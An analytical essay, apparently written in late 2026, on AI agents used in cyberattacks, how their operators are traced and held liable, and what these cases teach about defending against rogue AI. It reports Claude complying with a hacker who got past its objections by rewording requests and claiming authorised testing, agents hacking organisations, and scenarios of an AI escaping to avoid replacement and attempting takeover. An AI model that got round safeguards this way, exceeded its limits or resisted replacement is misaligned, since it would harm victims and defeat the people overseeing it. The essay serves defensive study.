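On 2 February 2026 somebody broke into a server where a software developer used Claude Code for website design and other harmless projects. Two weeks later the intruder copied the whole installation to another machine, according to the agent's logs, which the security research group OALABS analysed in *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that this machine also belonged to someone else. Its owner discovered the intrusion, downloaded the attacker's working folder and passed it to OALABS.

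The folder held more than 1,000 sessions with Claude and Codex, so many that the researchers had Claude write a program to help sort them. It also held other stolen Claude installations, which suggests that the attacker routinely took over strangers' agents.

Most of the attacker's requests were vague, such as "recon this". Claude looked up exposed services, found weaknesses, wrote the attack code and collected the data. The logs record break-ins at 14 or more companies. Claude raised nine policy objections and Codex raised one, or about one for every hundred sessions. The attacker said he was doing authorised security testing, and he usually got past an objection by rewording his request.

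Most of the objections came when the hacker asked how to make money from the stolen data, but he eventually received a list of strategies and a report titled "Goldmine", in which Claude ranked the companies by likely value. He failed to get Claude to help steal data from the accounts of one person and their family, according to BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies*. He also tried and failed to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency. Nothing in the logs confirms that he made any money.

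He had also asked Claude to edit his résumé, which contained his full name, location, education and LinkedIn profile. Later, while checking whether someone had broken into one of his own machines, he confirmed his home IP address to the agent. The flyingpenguin blog post *Mythos Buster* adds that his activity matched business hours in Addis Ababa. The researchers believe he is a young man living there.

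The résumé alone would not have been enough to identify the attacker, because the same installation contained the developer's old sessions and a name in the logs could have been the developer's. OALABS told the two users apart by putting the sessions in chronological order, and the IP address and working hours support its conclusion. The identification is strong, though no court has tested it. Anthropic's account records would probably have been less useful, since the attacker was using somebody else's installation.

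### BOSSAI and its twelve agents

On 4 November 2026 the security company Acronis published an investigation of one operator who had used 12 agents, in a system Acronis calls BOSSAI, against organisations in 11 countries. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* reports that Acronis found the system on a misconfigured development server with more than 90,000 files, including chat histories, attack tools, victims' data and about nine gigabytes of logs.

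Some of the agents wrote code, while others scanned websites or carried out attacks. They did not communicate with one another, so the operator coordinated their work. He assigned tasks and followed progress through the messaging apps WeChat and LINE, according to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026). He also kept instructions containing procedures and details about targets, which he reused across campaigns. Several tools ran without requiring approval, so the agents worked unattended at times, but he could still redirect them.

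The operator targeted hundreds of organisations. The agents could reach heart readings, vital signs and ambulance video through the Taipei fire department's patient-care platform, and they took case records from the city's emergency dispatch system. They collected about 206,800 residential phone records in Mexico. In Thailand, they identified 489 targets at 45 universities and took data from three of the universities.

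The commercial models helped build the system but resisted every request to find or exploit a weakness. Chinese commercial models with open code also refused, and lectured the operator on cyber law. He then turned to open-weight models running on rented graphics chips. They were less effective, and Acronis says the agents' many mistakes complicated his work.

This record is very different from the ten objections in OALABS's logs. The two operators used different models and may have worded their requests differently, so it is hard to say whether newer safeguards explain the difference.

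The refusals led the operator to run the models himself, so no model provider could read the prompts he sent them. He stored the evidence on his own server and left it unsecured. If he had secured the server, the refusals might have made him harder to trace, although the company that rented him the chips would still have had a customer record.

Acronis describes him as Taiwanese but does not know whether he belonged to any group. It says the activity looked like the work of a state-backed team.

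### An alias is a long way from an arrest

News reports often say that researchers have "identified" an attacker, which can mean they have an alias, a location, a person's name or a suspect in custody. Labels that researchers invent, such as Anthropic's GTG-2002, give less information than an alias, because they only group activity that is probably the work of one operator.

| Case | What investigators learned | Furthest result made public |
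|---|---|---|
| UAT-10147, tracked by Cisco Talos | The operator speaks Chinese | A researchers' label |
| ChaosGPT | The accounts that posted the videos and tweets | An alias |
| BOSSAI | The operator is Taiwanese | A nationality, which only suggests a location |
| OALABS attacker | Full name, city and home IP address | A named person, known to the researchers |
| South Korean ARTEX gang | Seven suspects | Arrests |

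Cisco Talos' *UAT 10147 Chinese speaking adversary integrates agentic AI into post compromise operations* shows that investigators can learn a lot about an attack without coming close to identifying the person behind it. It traces the operator's scripts step by step through a victim's server and gives the names of the disguised files.

A researcher can find an alias or a language without help. Linking an IP address to a name normally requires the internet company's customer records, which a researcher has no power to demand. OALABS didn't need those records because it had the résumé. An arrest then depends on police in the suspect's country taking up the case and on evidence that the suspect was the one typing.

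Nobody can yet calculate what share of operators end up in custody, because nobody knows how many operators there are. The published cases make operators look easier to identify than they are, since most came to light through an operator's mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of 1,000 operators are careless. Researchers find half of the careless ones and 2% of the careful ones, which gives 68 published cases. If they can name two in five of the careless operators they find and none of the careful ones, they name 20 people. That is 29% of the published cases but only 2% of all operators.

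### Who is legally responsible?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US law against hacking. Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* (2020) describes it as both a civil and a criminal law covering seven categories of conduct, so victims can sue under it and prosecutors can bring charges. In a criminal case, prosecutors must show that the defendant accessed a computer without authorisation or exceeded their authorisation. CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) explains that they must also be ready to prove the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

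This is not much of an obstacle when somebody launches an agent to break in. CyberScoop says that people who intend to profit from a scheme could face charges when a bot acts for them. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) is also certain that knowingly exploiting a flaw to get into another organisation's systems is a crime. The agent's logs may even make the case easier. The OALABS attacker repeatedly wrote that his work was authorised, but he would struggle to produce a client who had authorised it, and he had asked what the stolen data would sell for.

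A recent ruling may also help prosecutors. On 5 August 2026 an appeals court found Amazon unlikely to succeed in its claim that agents from the AI company Perplexity broke the CFAA by entering customers' Amazon accounts. Ropes & Gray's *In Law360 Attorneys Examine What Amazon v. Perplexity Decision Means* (2026) says the court treated the user, rather than the AI tool, as the one accessing the site. By that reasoning, the operator of a launched agent would be the intruder. But the result may depend on whether the user's own device contacts the site, and many launched agents run on rented servers. The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* notes that the Amazon case involved agents acting for human users, not fully autonomous models.

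An operator is much harder to convict when an unattended agent breaks in by its own choice. Mondaq's *Agentic AI And The Looming Problem Of Criminal Scienter* explains that most crimes require a guilty state of mind. It gives the hypothetical example of a struggling hospital that lets an agent choose billing codes and send invoices. If the agent overcharged, prosecutors would have to show what somebody at the hospital knew.

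Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer CyberScoop interviewed, argues that after several incidents AI companies can no longer claim they don't know that their agents might hack someone. The same argument would apply to an operator who saw his agent break into one system and left it running.

The author of an attack tool is further from the crime than the person who uses it. ARTEX's author, Autumn-27, denies responsibility for what criminals did with it. The Vanguard USA notes that The Record, a cybersecurity news site, has named the person behind the alias, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. But identifying him doesn't show that he committed a crime, and ARTEX has lawful uses. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the bureau can't punish people who "created something lawfully" that a criminal then altered and spread, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies.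 Who's legally responsible?* (2026). He was answering questions about AI models, but the same principle would seem to protect a tool's author, unless there was evidence that he built it for crime.

The debate over model providers mostly concerns their own agents. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on OpenAI's agents would read like a confession if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told CyberScoop that he would not be looking at a CFAA charge under the current law. CyberScoop notes that nobody at the AI companies had told the agents to hack anyone, which would make intent hard to prove. The Federal Trade Commission might instead treat such hacks as an unfair or deceptive business practice. Some states are exploring a similar route, and MLex (2026)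 reports that Alabama and 14 other states asked OpenAI in August to preserve documents, saying it may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws.

A provider is in a better legal position when a customer launched the agent, because someone outside the company chose the target. A victim could still sue for negligence, arguing that the provider failed to guard against foreseeable harm. BOSSAI would help the provider's defence, and the OALABS logs would help the victim.

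State AI laws do little to bring such cases to light. Those in California, New York and Illinois require developers to report only very large incidents, such as those causing more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026). Published figures for the criminal campaigns described so far are all far below that threshold.

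### Identifiers and customer checks

One proposed remedy is an agent identifier, a code that an agent would present to the services it uses. A provider or registry could link the code to a responsible person. Identifiers would help most with unattended agents. If MJ Rathbun had carried one, Shambaugh would have had somebody to contact while the agent was still running. They would help much less against criminals, because an operator running an open-weight model in his own harness could leave the identifier out, and a stolen agent would carry its rightful owner's. Websites could turn away agents without identifiers, but criminals would then have their agents pose as people.

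Companies could also check customers' identities before selling them model access or renting them servers, as banks do before opening accounts. These checks would catch people who pay under their own names, and might have linked BOSSAI's rented chips to its operator. They would not have caught the attacker in the OALABS case, who used other people's machines and agents.

Checks based on behaviour can flag far more harmless accounts than harmful ones when few customers run harmful agents. Suppose a provider has a million customers, 100 of whom run harmful agents. A check that catches 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag about 10,090 accounts, fewer than 1% of them harmful. Somebody would have to review the flagged accounts, and many of the harmless ones might belong to security professionals doing the work the OALABS attacker claimed to be doing.

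### When nobody is behind the agent

An agent with no operator would leave fewer of these traces. Its activity would not follow anyone's working hours, its logs would contain no personal errands, and no one would boast about it. Any account records would lead to the agent's victims or to an owner who had lost track of it.

In June 2026, less than three weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Bollinger and colleagues published the fullest attempt so far to work out what outsiders could still see. They interviewed 14 practitioners and adapted the Diamond Model, which investigators use to describe an intrusion by its adversary, infrastructure, capability and victim. Their version treats the AI system itself as the adversary. They describe one scenario in which an agent escapes and gathers resources, and another in which an organisation legitimately deploys an agent that gradually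 exceeds its limits. They consider the second more urgent because current agents already have the abilities it requires.

An escaped agent still needs a model and machines to run on. Investigators could look for unexpected copies in public records of internet addresses and public logs of websites' security certificates. They could also study what the agent produces, which the interviewees considered the most reliable behavioural evidence, especially when an agent does far more than its task requires or applies government-level skill to a trivial goal.

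The OALABS case weakens that last clue, because the attacker was a novice whose agent supplied skills he lacked. A mismatch between skill and purpose may therefore show that an agent is involved, but not whether a person launched it.

A lack of personal traces is also poor evidence that an agent has no human operator. If agents run by careful operators outnumber escaped systems by a hundred to one, and neither kind leaves personal traces, then an agent without such traces still has about a 99% chance of having an operator.

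Bollinger and colleagues don't expect public information to be enough to detect an uncontrolled system in real time or with high confidence. Much of the best evidence is in private records, such as providers' logs of requests to their models. They recommend arrangements for sharing this data with independent monitors funded from outside the AI industry.

### Does catching the operator stop the agent?

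Whether arresting an operator stops an agent depends on how much the agent relies on him. BOSSAI's agents could not pass work to one another, so the campaign would probably have wound down soon after an arrest. Tools that ran without approval might still have finished the jobs they had started.

The ARTEX agents that used stolen keys to access their model depended less on their operators. Arresting the operators would not by itself have stopped these agents while their machines stayed on.

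Police should secure the operator's machines, passwords and API keys before or during an arrest. Once an agent has copied itself to other people's machines, the operator may not know where the copies are. Punishing him will not remove them, just as convicting someone who wrote a computer worm does not clean the computers it infected.

Defenders can also stop an agent without knowing who launched it. In the OALABS case, the owner of the hacked server cleaned the machine before the researchers had worked out whose agent was on it. But the attacker had other stolen copies of Claude and could start again on someone else's server.

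## What do these cases teach about later, more capable rogue AI?

These cases probably teach defenders more about working with one another than about the opponent. Hosting companies, model providers, banks and police would have to respond to a system that escaped by itself much as they respond to a launched agent, and practice should make them faster. But the agents they practise on are mostly weak, and each has a person behind it who makes mistakes. Fourteen years of experience with computer worms made the response to them much quicker, but it was still too slow for the fastest worm.

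### What defenders can practise

*Personality Self-Replicators* calls agents that spread by copying their text files a possible "rehearsal for the larger threats we are likely to face". Unlike a computer virus, such an agent could work out its own way around an obstacle, as a more capable rogue AI would. Defenders would first face that ability in an opponent they could recover from losing to.

Much of responding to a rogue agent is ordinary administration. A hosting company has to decide what evidence justifies switching off a customer's server, and a bank has to know whom to call about an account that an agent is using. The answers are much the same whether a criminal or the agent itself chose the goal. Anthropic needed about ten days to find all of GTG-1002's accounts, and some of that work would presumably go faster a second time.

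How much practice helps depends on how fast agents spread. If practice cut the time between an agent's first copy and a coordinated shutdown from ten hours to two, then at the pace of Palisade's laboratory chain there would be about five agents to shut down instead of roughly 2,200.

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, by researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, recommends preparing dedicated teams and resources before a malicious AI escapes human control. It also proposes studying rogue AI in realistic conditions on a machine with no outside connections. Human-launched agents would also give these teams live cases, which include details that simulations tend to leave out, such as a hosting company taking two days to reply to an email.

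### Why the practice could mislead

The published cases overrepresent careless operators, so defenders who study them learn to catch careless people running mediocre agents. A detection rule that works well on those cases might miss careful operators entirely without anyone noticing.

Human operators also give investigators leads that a self-directed system would not. They want the stolen money in accounts they can use, they send their agents messages full of clues, and one operator asked his stolen agent to improve his résumé. A self-directed system would still need machines and a model, so hosting companies and model providers would keep most of their power over it, but the police would lose much of theirs.

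Blaming the harm on bad people may also misdirect effort. If most early damage comes from criminals, governments have good reason to pay for investigators, identity checks and account closures, but none of these changes a model that picks up a harmful goal in training. Training models to refuse harmful requests only partly helps, because an escaping system wouldn't be acting on a request. This worry is easy to overstate, though, because officials haven't focused only on crime. OpenAI's test incidents have led to a lawsuit from California and a Senate hearing.

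Repeated harmless failures could also make people complacent. Some journalists took ChaosGPT's failure as a reason to relax, and people may react the same way to an agent that scans fifty servers and breaks into none. These failures are weak evidence about what the next model can do, but a security team with a limited budget has to rank threats by the harm they have already caused.

The Los Alamos researchers describe a problem that defenders against worms never had. AI companies train models on text that includes defenders' methods for detecting malicious behaviour and their public debates about countering it, which the researchers compare to giving an adversary the war plans. A published account of how one agent gave itself away could help a later model avoid the same mistake. But keeping such accounts secret would also hurt defenders, most of whom learn about new attacks from them.

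### The Morris worm and SQL Slammer

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network without anyone's help. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the first one to spread widely over the Internet on 2 November 1988. It disrupted most major US research centres by using up their computers' capacity. SQL Slammer, another worm, began spreading on 25 January 2003 through machines running Microsoft's SQL Server database software. People launched both worms and then lost control of them, which is not yet known to have happened with any agent.

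| | Morris worm, 1988 | SQL Slammer, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines infected | Somewhere between 1,000 and 6,000 | At least 75,000 |
| Speed | Thousands of machines overnight, by the higher estimate | More than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes |
| Repair for the flaws | Within two days after release | Six months before release |
| Defenders' response | Most sites had removed it after two days | Many sites filtered its traffic within an hour |
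| Author | Named by a newspaper within three days, convicted in 1990 | Unknown |

The usual estimate that the Morris worm infected 6,000 machines is poorly supported. According to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, someone took an estimate that 10% of machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were infected and applied it to the whole Internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly put the total between 1,000 and 3,000. About 60,000 computers were connected at the time, so these estimates imply that the worm infected between 2% and 10% of them.

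The Slammer figures are much better. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, which is a minimum because flaws in the worm hid some machines from their monitors. They measured a doubling time of 8.5 seconds in the first minute, and a rough calculation supports this. The worm tried addresses at random, and with 75,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion possible addresses, about one try in 57,000 would succeed. At the average of 4,000 tries a second, each copy would find a victim about every 14 seconds, and the population would double in about ten seconds. At 8.5 seconds per doubling, one copy would become 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. The real spread took longer because the copies clogged the networks they were using.

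The Morris worm of 1988 exposed problems in coordinating a response. People who found it didn't know whom to tell, and sites that disconnected to protect themselves also cut themselves off from news of the repairs. Los Alamos, the laboratory whose researchers now recommend standing teams for rogue AI, received conflicting advice on which repair to use. Within about two weeks, the US defence research agency DARPA had founded the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT). It had five staff at Carnegie Mellon University and more than 100 specialists on call, but no authority to enforce its recommendations.

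GAO noted in 1989 that nobody had yet applied the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to a worm and that the act left some of its terms undefined. Morris's conviction the following year showed that prosecutors could use it against the author of a worm, though he received probation and community service rather than prison.

Other lessons, such as the need to repair known flaws, were learned less well, even in the short term. In October 1988 programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, released a repair for a flaw in a file-transfer program. In November and December, just after the worm, intruders used that flaw to break into several sites. Mitre, a research organisation, had repaired many of its computers but not the one the intruders found. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which the worm had already cost an estimated $100,000, a supplier had not yet provided the repair for some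 machines. SQL Slammer later spread entirely through machines whose owners had not installed a six-month-old repair.

Some of the success against the 1988 worm depended on the Internet being small, so it could not last as the network grew. CERIAS (2023), a computer security centre at Purdue University, estimates that the network then had fewer than 100,000 machines and that only a few thousand people worked in systems administration and security. University experts could do most of the work of clearing the worm. A Cairn or ARTEX campaign in 2026 involves model companies, hosting companies and victims in many countries, most of whom have never dealt with each other.

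By 2003 defenders acted much faster. Many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour of its release, but by then it had already reached almost every machine it could. The filters reduced congestion but prevented no infections. The practice that would cut an agent outbreak from 2,200 copies to five, by shortening the response from ten hours to two, would not have helped against Slammer because it had finished spreading before even a two-hour response could begin.

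Bradner (2003) recalls that readers were somewhat sceptical when Staniford, Paxson and Weaver argued a year earlier that people would struggle to react to a fast worm in time. After Slammer, the three and others concluded that defences against fast worms had to be automatic. Experience with slower worms had not led most people to build such defences.

Defenders were also lucky that Slammer's traffic was easy to recognise and used a channel that few important services needed, so blocking it did little damage. Moore and colleagues point out that if the worm had used the channel for ordinary web pages, filtering might have done more harm than the worm itself. An agent that browses the web and calls a commercial model is closer to that case, because its traffic looks like ordinary users' traffic.

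Finding the author also became harder. Morris had phoned a friend, who posted an anonymous warning with instructions for stopping the worm, though the overloaded network delayed it by more than a day. Slammer's author left almost no clues. The same team's journal article, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), reports that the code contained no signature, comments or names, that its author had borrowed much of it from a published attack, and that nobody could find the first infected machine. Investigators may therefore be unable to identify a suspect even when a person launched the program.

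In Dark Reading's *The Morris Worm Turns 30*, Eugene Spafford, who fought the worm at Purdue and was among the first to analyse it, says that the network community learned a lot from it but still hasn't fully applied the lessons. This fits the record fairly well, since people founded institutions and tested laws quickly but were much slower to install fixes and build automatic defences.

Present agents spread much more slowly than Slammer. Even the laboratory rate of one copy every 54 minutes is slower than that of Code Red, a 2001 worm that doubled every 37 minutes and infected more than 359,000 machines. Agents are slow partly because they have to move a model of many gigabytes. An agent that copied only its text files would be slightly smaller than Nimda, another worm of that period. It would spend most of its time finding and breaking into machines, and better models could do both faster.

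### Which of the four features would last?

Each of the four features claimed for early human-launched agents supports particular defences, which would weaken if the feature disappeared.

| Feature | Defences that depend on it | Defences that would still work without it |
|---|---|---|
| Modest capability | Alarms that a person answers; counting on an agent's mistakes | Installed repairs, required logins, automatic blocking |
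| Human backer | Freezing payments, checking customers' identities, arresting the operator | Switching off machines and access to models |
| Public traces | Decoy servers, scans for open control panels | Hosts' and providers' private records |
| Identifiable operator | Prosecution, threats of punishment, agent identifiers | Removing copies; suing the developer of an escaped system |

Of the limits on these early agents, modest capability is the least likely to last, and measured ability at self-replication has already risen steeply. The more durable defences remove the opportunity for attack. A patched machine was safe from Slammer however fast the worm spread, and requiring a login would stop even a clever agent unless it could steal one. An alarm that alerts an administrator helps only if the agent works slowly enough for the administrator to respond.

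Agents already need a backer less in one respect, because ARTEX agents covered their model costs with stolen keys, though nobody has shown an agent covering all its costs for long. A more capable system might also find new human helpers after its launch. *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that people could help an agent at any stage because it persuaded or paid them, or out of misguided ideology. If so, police experience of finding accomplices would apply even to a system that nobody had launched.

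Later rogue AI will probably leave different traces. Open control panels and careless messages come from operators, and better software or a more careful person could eliminate them. Running a large model will still take powerful chips, electricity and network traffic, so the companies that supply these will still have some evidence, though less of it would be visible to the public. An agent could also go quiet once it had spread. Moore and colleagues warned that a better-designed worm than Slammer might have stopped searching after infecting every vulnerable machine and stayed dormant on more than 75,000 of them. Defenders who had learned to look for the traffic from its searching would then have had little to find.

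An identifiable operator would also be of little use against a self-directed system, although a system that had escaped from a company would usually have a known developer whom victims could sue and regulators could question. The Los Alamos paper argues that deterrence requires an opponent who notices threats, weighs consequences and changes course to avoid punishment, and that a self-preserving AI outside human control is unlikely to respond this way. Sanctions, legal liability and even force might have no effect on such an AI, it argues, once the AI could copy itself and secure its own computing power. The paper also warns that AI could make attacks by people very hard to trace, which Slammer's author achieved in 2003 without AI.

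### Weak replicators first, then an escape

In *AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025), a fictional scenario published in May 2025, human-launched agents come before an escape. The scenario builds on *AI 2027*, a story about the race to advanced AI in which the fictional company OpenBrain leads the field. In Ånestrand's version, the first AI able to copy itself across the internet and run without human control appears in early 2026. About six months later, somebody openly releases a sufficiently capable model, and the first wave of rogue AIs begins.

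In Ånestrand's story, some people launch agents with poor safeguards, while others deliberately release them with instructions to replicate and some cryptocurrency to start with. By November 2026 there are about 100,000 agents. Of these, 70% earn money, 20% conduct cyberwarfare for governments, 7% pursue miscellaneous goals and 3% are destructive, including some modeled on ChaosGPT. Most of the money-makers still pay the people who launched them, although nobody can control them.

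These agents do damage, including attacks on power grids and water plants, but most of their attacks fail. They can improve themselves only slightly and remain far less capable than the AI companies' own systems. In October 2027, Agent-4, the most sophisticated AI so far, learns that OpenBrain plans to replace it with a safer system. It escapes, spreads quickly and starts building a more capable successor.

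By then governments have had more than a year of practice. They have formed teams to hunt rogue AIs, begun monitoring computing power and required cloud companies to check their customers' identities thoroughly. These measures don't contain Agent-4, and the second generation of rogue AIs was already getting past most of them, because people had designed them for weaker models. In one episode a hosting company notices that several accounts are buying huge amounts of computing power with cryptocurrency. Its staff realise that an AI is probably responsible, but reporting it would probably mean losing the equipment without compensation, so someone at the company copies the model and sells access to it. A government could address this problem now, for example by promising to compensate hosting companies that report rogue AIs.

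The early agents do prepare people politically. Constant smaller crises keep up public support for international cooperation, and Agent-4's escape then pushes the United States and China into building a trustworthy AI together. In the end, Agent-4's successor negotiates a settlement that gives it territory in space. The story is therefore mixed evidence that experience with early agents helps with later ones, because governments gain the will to cooperate but very little ability to contain the stronger system.

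Ånestrand expected about 100,000 rogue AIs by mid-November 2026, but by then nobody had publicly confirmed a single agent that its operator could not recall. His technical expectations were closer to what happened, since Palisade had shown an open-weight model copying itself across four machines in May. The absence of a wave of rogue agents suggests that he underestimated the practical obstacles, such as finding suitable machines, or overestimated how many people want to give up control of an agent. It is little evidence about Agent-4, because an AI can escape from a company without a wave of launched agents beforehand.

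### Could defending AI systems keep pace?

Defenders will have AI as well, but how much it would help is disputed. In 2022, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes wrote about defending the world against out-of-control artificial general intelligences (AGIs), which are roughly AIs that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In the discussion of his series on brain-like AGI from that year, Max Ra quotes a passage, apparently by Byrnes, on the advantages that out-of-control AGIs would have over good ones. According to the passage, they could steal resources, lie to people and institutions, and cause wars, pandemics and blackouts. They would also avoid the difficulty of coordinating many people and organizations.

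Criminal agents already have some of these advantages. The ARTEX agents ran on stolen keys, while the companies defending against them paid for their own software. Stopping Palisade's chain of copies would have required action by three hosting companies. These advantages have not been decisive so far. Automatic blocking stopped some ARTEX intrusions, and model providers have closed accounts that attackers depended on.

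Thiessen makes the same case in *Michael Thiessen's Shortform* with the example of an AI guarding a house. The AI can't just wait for an attack, because an attacker might cut off its power or destroy the chip it runs on. To be safe, it would have to monitor and control far more than the house, possibly the whole world. The example fits physical sabotage better than the break-ins of 2026. The servers that stopped the Hermes agent required a login, and their owners didn't have to control anything else.

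Others expect stronger systems to hold weaker ones in check. In October 2022 the forum user aogara commented under *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* that "Stronger AI can protect us against weaker AI". aogara argued that even if anybody could train an AGI at home, it would not follow that anybody could destroy the world from home. The comment addresses the same worry, though it was not a reply to Byrnes.

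Which side is right may depend on where the rogue system comes from. A criminal with an open-weight model is usually behind the leading companies, so defenders can use a better model. A system that escapes from one of those companies could be the strongest in existence, and defenders could at best match it. The Hugging Face attack already involved an unreleased OpenAI model. Success against launched agents would then make defenders look readier than they are, because they would have won with better models, an advantage they would not have against an escaped system.

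AI launched by humans could also be the dangerous kind later on. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* imagines many people owning AGIs that follow orders and can improve themselves. It describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma played only once, in which each owner does better by attacking even though all would be better off if nobody did. In this scenario, the first attacker probably wins by hiding while its AI rapidly gets more capable. If that is right, early incidents with weak agents lose most of their value as practice, because defenders would still have only one chance against a strong one. The argument depends on an AI being able to improve itself that quickly in hiding, which no incident so far shows.

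Defenders might also get some practice from systems that escape on their own. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* argues that misaligned systems could first attempt takeover before they are stronger than humanity. A system that expects its makers to shut it down or replace it might prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat. Agent-4 makes a similar choice in Ånestrand's story, though with better odds. A system might also be overconfident, or want something short of taking over the world. Defenders would learn more from these failed attempts than from human-launched agents, because no human would have supplied the goal, the accounts or the money.

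The closest real examples are the developer incidents of 2025 and 2026. METR could read the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack and describe how the agents reasoned, which outsiders can rarely do with a criminal's agents. But companies choose what to release, and sometimes release it many months after the event.
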